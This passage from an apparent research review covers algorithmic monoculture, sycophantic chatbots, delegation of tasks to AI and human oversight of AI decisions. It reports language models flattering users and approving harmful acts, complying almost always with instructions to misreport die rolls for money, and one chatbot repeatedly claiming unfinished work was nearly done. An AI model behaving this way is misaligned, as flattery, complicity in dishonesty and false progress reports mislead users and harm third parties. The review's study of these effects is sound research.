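The other argument is that decisions can get worse overall when everyone relies on the same system, even if that system is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if both used their human evaluators.

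In an invented example, two firms choose from two equally strong candidates and a weak one. A human evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first but ranks them second 50% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses first gets a strong candidate. The other firm takes the algorithm's second choice, so the weak candidate gets a job in 50 of 100 rounds.

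If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the weak candidate in 20 rounds. In the other 80, the second firm's evaluator has to compare the weak candidate with the remaining strong one, and gets it wrong 35% of the time. That figure is the 20% of cases in which the evaluator ranks the weak candidate first, plus half of the 30% in which the weak candidate comes second, because the first firm may already have hired the person ranked above. This adds 28 rounds, for a total of 48. The human evaluators are less accurate than the algorithm, but the second firm gets a separate ranking instead of choosing from what remains of the one its rival used. Even so, neither firm gains by abandoning the algorithm on its own, because its chance of hiring the weak candidate would rise from 25% to 27.5%.

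"Social welfare" in the theorem means the total quality of the people hired, so the result covers employers' interests but not what happens to rejected applicants. The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect. But if a bad employee can cost a firm more than they produce, sharing it can turn an overall gain into an overall loss.

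Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When each firm picks its own best source of advice, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The proof shows that either the firms are already hiring people worth half the best total, perhaps at different firms, or enough of the best arrangement's recruits are still available that some firm would gain by changing its source of advice.

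The result covers any number of firms and sources of advice, and Kleinberg and colleagues find it reassuring, but losing up to half is still a lot. The guarantee also assumes that no hire has negative value and that, for any two candidates, each source is at least as likely to rank them correctly as incorrectly. A tool that consistently underrates one kind of applicant could violate the second assumption. If sources can violate it without limit, the loss can also grow without limit.

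### The same person, rejected everywhere

A shared screening tool can harm applicants even when it makes far fewer mistakes than employers screening separately. Suppose 100,000 good applicants each apply to the same five employers. The employers could screen independently, each wrongly rejecting 20% of the applicants, or they could all use one tool that wrongly rejects 10%.

| | Five independent employers | One shared tool |
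|---|---|---|
| Good applicants each employer wrongly rejects | 20% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Good applicants whom all five reject | 32 | 10,000 |

The chance that five independent employers all wrongly reject the same applicant is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,100. If they share the tool, the chance is one in ten. The tool halves the number of wrongful rejections, but they all fall on the same 10,000 people. Society has never had to plan for this, because a second bank or doctor has usually meant a second opinion.

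Real employers are never fully independent, since they read the same CVs and care about many of the same things. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games, using its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. As a rough guide, at the average rejection rate of 42%, four independent decisions would reject about 3% of people from every position, and a single shared decision would reject 42%. The actual figure was closer to the one for independent decisions. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, again more than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect several applications.

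These records come from one vendor, end in 2022, and include no separate measure of applicant quality, so some people may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuitable. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections looked independent. But the earlier researchers designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in quality, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if each employer's own staff screened them.

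When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people apply for only a few jobs, so they can still be rejected from all of them. In a further simulation, applicants had to apply to about 25 positions to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Buying from different companies may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, but if the pattern continues, newer models will make fewer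 errors, but those errors will be more alike. Someone who checks one chatbot's advice by asking another would learn less than they think. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that shared biases in language models also lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

In Farrell and Shalizi's account of AI, developers train statistical models to do well on average, even though the models then do worse in rare situations. Errors are therefore likely to affect people with unusual histories, and a shared tool would repeat those errors wherever it was used.

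Kim and colleagues also found some benefits. In their simulated job market, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. Firms did best when they used the latest models, despite the correlated errors. Monoculture can therefore benefit employers and most successful applicants while a minority are rejected everywhere. Neither average outcomes nor a single employer's accuracy figures would show the harm to that minority.

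### Models that learn from the people they advise

Shared advice may also change over time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a feedback loop in which models learn from records of human behaviour, people act on the models' advice, and later models learn from what those people did. This differs from "model collapse", in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models wrote. Developers can reduce model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or keeping older data, but neither measure shows how people today would behave if AI had never advised them.

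The loop's effect depends on how many people follow the advice. Suppose half of the couples in a certain kind of quarrel would separate if left to themselves. A chatbot recommends separating 10 percentage points more often than couples in its training data separated, and each new version learns from what couples did last time. If half the couples follow the advice and the rest decide for themselves, the share who separate rises gradually from 50% and settles at 60%. If four-fifths follow it, the share settles at 90%. The chatbot's bias is the same in both cases, but in the second, fewer couples decide for themselves and so provide independent evidence of what couples want.

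Parts of the loop already exist. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that recommendation systems shape users' later interests, and those interests then become data for new recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and models from other companies later proved easy to prompt into the same behaviour. There is less evidence for everyday decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. They say nobody has yet studied what happens when the next model is trained on that more uniform work.

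Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think sameness is inevitable. They expect it to weaken if people use models from different cultures, ask their questions in different ways, get personalised answers, test the advice against opposing arguments, or distrust it. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies can share the same errors, which casts some doubt on whether using models from different cultures would help. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the effect to be strongest where a few companies supply similar advice to people who have few other sources of expertise. The tenants who cannot afford a lawyer are in this position, and they are also among the people with the most to gain from a chatbot.

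## Experiments on personal advice and on dealing with people through AI

The feedback loop between models and couples works only if people act on a chatbot's advice, which experiments can test. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbots rather than to the kind of person who would choose each one. But most of these experiments last minutes or weeks, whereas a marriage can last decades.

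### Flattering replies and the willingness to apologise

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users, or approve of what they do, more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, first measured how common it is. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini:

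- 3,027 requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all from writers whom other users had voted to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

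These rates count only replies that explicitly took a side. The median model did so in 885 of its replies to the 3,027 requests for advice. The human approval rate for the Reddit quarrels is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the forum had condemned, but they got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US to test how such replies affect readers. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, they recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products did. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and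 how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with replies in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
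| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chats are the most realistic test, and they had the smallest effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so a single conversation changes their minds less. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. The effect on a serious quarrel could be larger or smaller.

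Most of these results are about what people said they would do. The closest evidence to actual behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. The 10% is therefore the difference between the effects of two chatbots, and the critical one may have caused part of it. Suppose people would rate their willingness to reconcile at 4.8 after talking to nobody, 5.0 after the critical chatbot and 4.5 after the flattering one. Flattery would then have caused only 0.3 of the 0.5-point gap.

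### Why people preferred flattery, and why a label did not help

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because people enjoy thinking of themselves as decent, and an approving reply lets them do so without having to change anything. Participants often didn't notice they were being flattered, and described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less to disagree with.

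A company that trains its model on users' ratings will tend to make it more flattering, and a rival that trains its model to disagree may lose customers. This is a small version of the argument from competition, and some of the harm falls on users' friends and partners.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether telling people that a reply came from AI would reduce the effect of its approval. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Participants who thought the reply came from AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but approval changed their view of the quarrel about as much as it did for the others. Knowing the source gave them no more information about the quarrel, and they still had not heard the other person's side.

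An older experiment on lying for money had a similar result. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports that advice from GPT-2, a much weaker model, greatly increased dishonesty, even when people knew AI had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. People may follow a machine's advice most readily when it permits them to do what they already wanted to do.

Warning users that chatbots tend to take their side might work better than a label, because it would give them a reason to discount the approval itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest such warnings but did not test one in their experiments.

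### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the neutral comparison and followed people for longer. To produce neutral replies, they had GPT-4o write a reply and then removed any approving language in a second step. The 1,364 participants, all US adults, either held 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

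People who used the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains much of the drop in satisfaction, because other people seem less understanding when compared with the chatbot.

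A drop of 0.19 points is small but, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. It would have to last, though, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it does. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, which probably made the effect larger than it is in ordinary use. Their chatbot also forgot each conversation afterwards, which may have made the effect smaller, because a product that remembers its users might make them feel better understood. The comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people would have been happier with no chatbot.

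The flattering chatbot did not make people less humble about their own opinions or make them feel less understood by others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This is some evidence that the critical chatbot produced part of the effect in Cheng's experiments, but it is not conclusive, because people can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

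There was more evidence that the chatbot might replace a conversation. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected that making that person understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The differences were again small. If the woman with the failing relationship felt this way, she might not ring her sister, who then couldn't tell her that she was being unfair.

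Offering a choice of chatbots did not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

### Do newer models flatter less?

Cheng and colleagues measured models that companies have since replaced, so the 49% figure does not describe the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. The models' age matters less for the experiments on users, because researchers told the model whether to flatter, and approval from a newer model would probably be at least as persuasive.

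There is little evidence on how AI sycophancy has changed. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor GPT-5 on 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rated the replies without knowing who or what had written them. They found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic but preferred GPT-4o on the other measures, which included warmth and likely effectiveness. A company that reduces one kind of flattery could therefore lose some of its users' goodwill.

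The raters also preferred both models to the most popular human reply, and the gap grew when they considered long-term benefit. Human replies are a relevant baseline because many people who ask a chatbot for advice would otherwise have asked strangers online. But a post about getting up earlier seldom involves a second person with a grievance, so a chatbot could be very good at this kind of advice and still advise poorly on a quarrel.

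Sycophancy may be worst in advice about relationships. Anthropic's 2026 study of real conversations, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that its chatbot was sycophantic most often when people asked for relationship advice. This measurement is more recent than Cheng's but covers only one company's product.

The neutral chatbot in the three-week experiment shows that a developer can remove much of the flattery with a fairly simple extra step. It is less clear whether companies will do so if most users prefer the flattering version.

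### Did people follow the advice?

Flattery matters more if people act on what they read. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether they do in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice.

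In the experiment, about 76% of people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who talked to it about their hobbies. The 76% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a chatbot can direct most people's personal decisions after a single conversation.

Many of the 59.5% may have followed the advice, since hobby advice is often easy and pleasant to follow. Nobody checked what people did, so others may have reported doing things the chatbot had mentioned but they would have done anyway, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The same factors could have raised the figure for personal advice.

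The remaining 16 percentage points are also an imprecise measure of the chatbot's influence. People worried about their health already have a reason to act, which people chatting about gardening may not have. The hobby group also received suggestions, although fewer. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need a comparison group with the same problems who got no advice, or who got it from a friend or a leaflet. A comparison with a friend would also be directly relevant to displacement, which this experiment did not measure.

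A more worrying result is that people were not noticeably less likely to follow high-stakes advice than trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. It could also mean that the advice was sensible, since their software flagged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages as potentially harmful and replaced them before participants saw them. Following good advice after thinking it over is not AI delegation, and the study didn't record whether people had checked the advice or asked anyone else.

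Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had gone, and well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements. Because this was true even for advice about hobbies, a more likely explanation than the advice itself is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

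About 6% to 8% of participants in each group rose above a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, whatever they had talked about. Without the comparison between groups, readers could easily have blamed the advice for those cases. The experiment found neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm, but it tested one conversation with a filtered model, so it provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night.

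### Models that know the user

People who use a chatbot every day may get advice based on what they told it in earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of this in September 2026. Participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. The results cover the 992 people who finished the study and passed at least one attention check.

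Personalisation made little difference. People whose model knew about them felt no closer to it, accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, and regretted sharing information no more than people whose model knew nothing about them. On the first day they were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because such familiarity seemed presumptuous so early on. Luettgau and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, with 77.7% of people following personalised advice and 73.6% following advice that was not personalised. Neither result supports the idea that knowing a few facts about someone gives a chatbot great power over them.

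Repeated use had a larger effect. As the days passed, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the model, think it more competent and have more intimate conversations with it. They also became more accepting of people seeking friendship or care from chatbots. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking other people for advice fell among participants whose model remembered past conversations or knew nothing about them, but not among those whose model had the questionnaire profile. One explanation they offer is that a model drawing on survey data seems recognisably mechanical and so less like a substitute for a friend. If that is right, a design that reminds users they are dealing with a machine could protect some human contact, even though Cheng's label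 did not protect people's judgement.

The fall in comfort may be a sign of displacement, and it fits the three-week experiment on flattery. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the fall may have come from spending five days thinking about relationships. Discussing boundaries and strained friendships every day might make anyone warier of other people for a while. Comfort was also self-reported, and the study did not record whether participants stopped asking their friends for advice.

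### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

AI agents raise a different problem from AI advisers, because they can do things for people that those people would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In many of them, participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while claiming a six every time would earn 60.

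Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

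The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. The likely explanation is that a person who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking of herself as a cheat.

The 15% figure should not be applied to chatbots. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating, about the same share as when people had to write explicit rules. There was also no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents. The dial is closer to telling an AI agent to "get the best deal" without saying how.

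The larger difference was in how often people and language models followed the instructions. Köbis and colleagues passed the instructions to 975 people and several language models. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across this task and a similar one about tax, people complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

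This is a very direct form of displacement. An employee who might refuse an improper order is a check on the person giving it, and an organisation loses that check when it gives her work to software that obeys. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loss in armies and police forces. The experiment had only a few cents at stake, so it is weak evidence about soldiers, but it is reasonable evidence that people refuse some orders that these models carried out.

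In the tax task, participants earned money and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. People instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person. The models complied with roughly 60% of requests for full cheating, a lower rate than in the die task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong.

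Adding a warning to the instructions helped. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in that particular task and appeared at the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness and integrity helped less. Specific warnings are hard to use widely because developers cannot write a separate ban for every possible lie. The models in these experiments are now old, and current agents could be more or less willing to cheat, so the compliance rates need to be measured again.

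The experiments also suggest that people may not delegate everything they can. In the later studies, after participants had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time. Employees may not have that choice if their firm has already bought an AI agent.

### How people treat a partner who uses AI

Delegating a decision to AI also changes how the person on the other side behaves. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people who played economic games for money. In a typical game, one player can trust another with money that grows if they cooperate, and the other can share the gains or keep them. In some rounds, a language model made the other player's decision.

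Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that participants were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that AI was deciding for their partner, and that everyone ended up worse off. Participants behaved normally when they were unsure whether AI was involved.

People in Dvorak's study seem to have reacted to the AI's involvement itself, rather than punishing a partner for not bothering to decide. According to the study's preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), they treated a partner who had chosen to delegate about the same as one whose decision AI had taken over at random. Their scores on an index of prosocial behaviour, which combined their decisions, were 0.53 and 0.55 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Most also thought it fairly appropriate to delegate openly.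 Punishing partners for delegating would have fit the general disapproval of AI users that earlier research found, according to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026).

Participants were also keen to use AI secretly. They delegated 42% of their decisions when the other player would not know, and they expected others to do the same. This did not reduce players' total earnings, so suspicion alone apparently did not make people less cooperative. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that trust will collapse once any message might come from AI.

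The result suggests that requiring officials to say when AI is deciding could make claimants less cooperative. Staying silent would avoid this but deceive them. That is probably unacceptable for a public office, because claimants need to know how it reached a decision in order to challenge it. Cheng tested whether disclosure protects the person who takes the advice, while Dvorak's experiment shows how disclosure affects someone dealing with a person who has handed over a decision.

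These games can't show how people would react to AI use in close relationships, because the players were strangers who played for small sums and had no reason to expect further contact. A husband who finds out that a chatbot wrote his wife's apology may feel much worse than a player who suspects that AI chose a number, or he may not mind if she struggles with words and meant what the apology said. The reaction measured in the games may also fade as people get used to AI agents.

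### Delegates that help people cooperate

Delegation can also make people behave better. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial in a "collective risk dilemma". In these games, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone risks losing their money if the fund falls short. Players who decide one round at a time may hold back in the hope that others will pay. Committing to a plan through an agent could reduce that temptation and may also stop them from retaliating when someone else pays too little.

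In the die-roll experiments, delegation let people lie without explicitly telling the agent to. In the collective game, everyone gains if the group reaches its target, so an agent that sticks to a cooperative plan also serves its owner's interests. The effect of delegation on honesty and cooperation therefore seems to depend on the task and on how people instruct the agent. Han and colleagues treat it as an open question.

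They also describe experiments in which very simple programs helped groups of people coordinate. In one, a few bots that sometimes acted at random improved coordination across a network of human players. A group can get stuck when each member is waiting for someone else to change, and an unexpected move can free it. In another, bots that always cooperated sustained cooperation among people who might otherwise have given up on it. Neither result required an advanced model, so the bots' usefulness did not come from greater capability.

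These helpers had no commercial interests. Real agents may belong to companies or act for groups with conflicting aims, but Han and colleagues point out that most models of mixed human and AI populations assume the machines act independently. If two people used agents from the same company to divide their belongings after a separation, they might reach an agreement quickly, but they would have reason to ask whose idea of fairness it reflected.

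*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which even moral AI delegates can have side effects. They leave each person's values as they are but change how others respond and who profits, which can change which values are common in the population over time. For instance, a selfish person whose agent always deals fairly might enjoy the benefits of a good reputation without becoming less selfish. An experiment lasting a few weeks could not detect this kind of change in a population.

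## Trials of people making decisions with AI

Nobody checked the machines' false reports of die rolls, but organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually keep a person who can overrule it. In hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Critics of the prediction often base their case on this person's oversight. AI can take over much of the work without doing much harm if she catches its mistakes, but if she approves whatever it proposes, it has replaced her judgement even though she still signs every decision.

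### What a reviewer needs

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and enough mental engagement to contest what a system proposes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents and found that seven of them ask for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines it precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the other relevant evidence. Together, the two accounts give roughly five conditions, which in the benefits office would look like this:

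- Time: the officer can read the whole file before she has to decide.
- Information: she has evidence about the claimant that doesn't come from the system, and some idea of why it flagged him.
- Skill: she could judge the file without the software.
- Authority: she can clear a claimant without asking a manager.
- A reason to disagree: approving a bad flag costs her something, or at least she finds out about it later.

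One condition can't make up for another. A skilled officer with three minutes per file is not much better than an unskilled one.

In an invented example, a new officer receives 60 flagged files a day, and one flag in ten is wrong. A proper check takes half an hour because she has to compare the claim with bank records. In her first week she spends five hours a day checking ten files properly and two and a half hours on the other 50. On average, only one of the day's six wrong flags is among those ten. To clear that claimant she has to write a justification, whereas approving an investigation takes one click. Nobody tells her what happens to the people she approves for investigation. By her third month she has stopped opening the bank records and approves nearly every investigation.

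She now approves investigations without properly reviewing them, although nobody ordered her to. The office's records show that a human approved every investigation, and that the approval rate is close to 100%, as it would be if the system were nearly perfect. The office could check whether she is really reviewing the files by adding some that it knows to be innocent and counting how many she clears.

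Reviewers never learn about some mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, includes a worked example in which software watches recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The outcomes it lists are how long hiring takes and how well the people hired later do their jobs. If the software scored a good applicant too low and she wasn't hired, neither outcome would reveal the mistake, because the employer would never see her work.

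### When people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. People may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or act on a false alarm. Experts show this bias too. Green reports that London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

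In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which someone adopts an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

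In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the third experiment, researchers paid some of the 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

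| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones and people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If people had behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, one that was right on about 36% of the puzzles would have left their average score unchanged, and a more accurate one would have raised it. Cognitive surrender can therefore improve decisions on average. But a reviewer's job is to catch the mistakes that remain, and most of these participants did not catch them.

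Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Even so, people who received both did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

More time did not help people reject bad advice. In the second experiment, participants with a 30-second limit followed 72% of the wrong answers they saw, and participants with no limit followed 75%. The time limit lowered scores, but apparently not by making people more likely to follow wrong answers. If a benefits office gave its officer more time for each file and changed nothing else, she might still approve the same files.

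People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. The tasks were puzzles with little at stake, and participants had no professional duty to check the AI's answers. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments did not cover all the ways people use AI, and that AI improves judgement in many settings.

People may not become more careful even after noticing an AI's error. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped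 her so much in other parts of her life. Because the study included only daily users, it would have missed anyone who gave up chatbots after a similar failure.

### Are people and AI better together?

A human reviewer who misses some of an AI's mistakes is still worth having if the two do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with AI that predates today's chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

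The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI produced a combination that beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
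|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They say this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. For yes-or-no questions, at least, overruling the system improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the times she does it. Someone who overruled the hotel-review system in 20 of 100 cases and was right in 8 of them would correct 8 mistakes and add 12, lowering accuracy from 73% to 69%.

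Organisations have most reason to adopt a system when it is better than their staff, but in those cases reviewers, on average, made its decisions worse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on oversight to limit the harm. The comparison sets a high standard, though, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better. An average also counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who adds ten trivial mistakes but prevents one wrongful imprisonment lowers the score, even though most courts would still want her.

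Generative AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and her colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested must be old by now.

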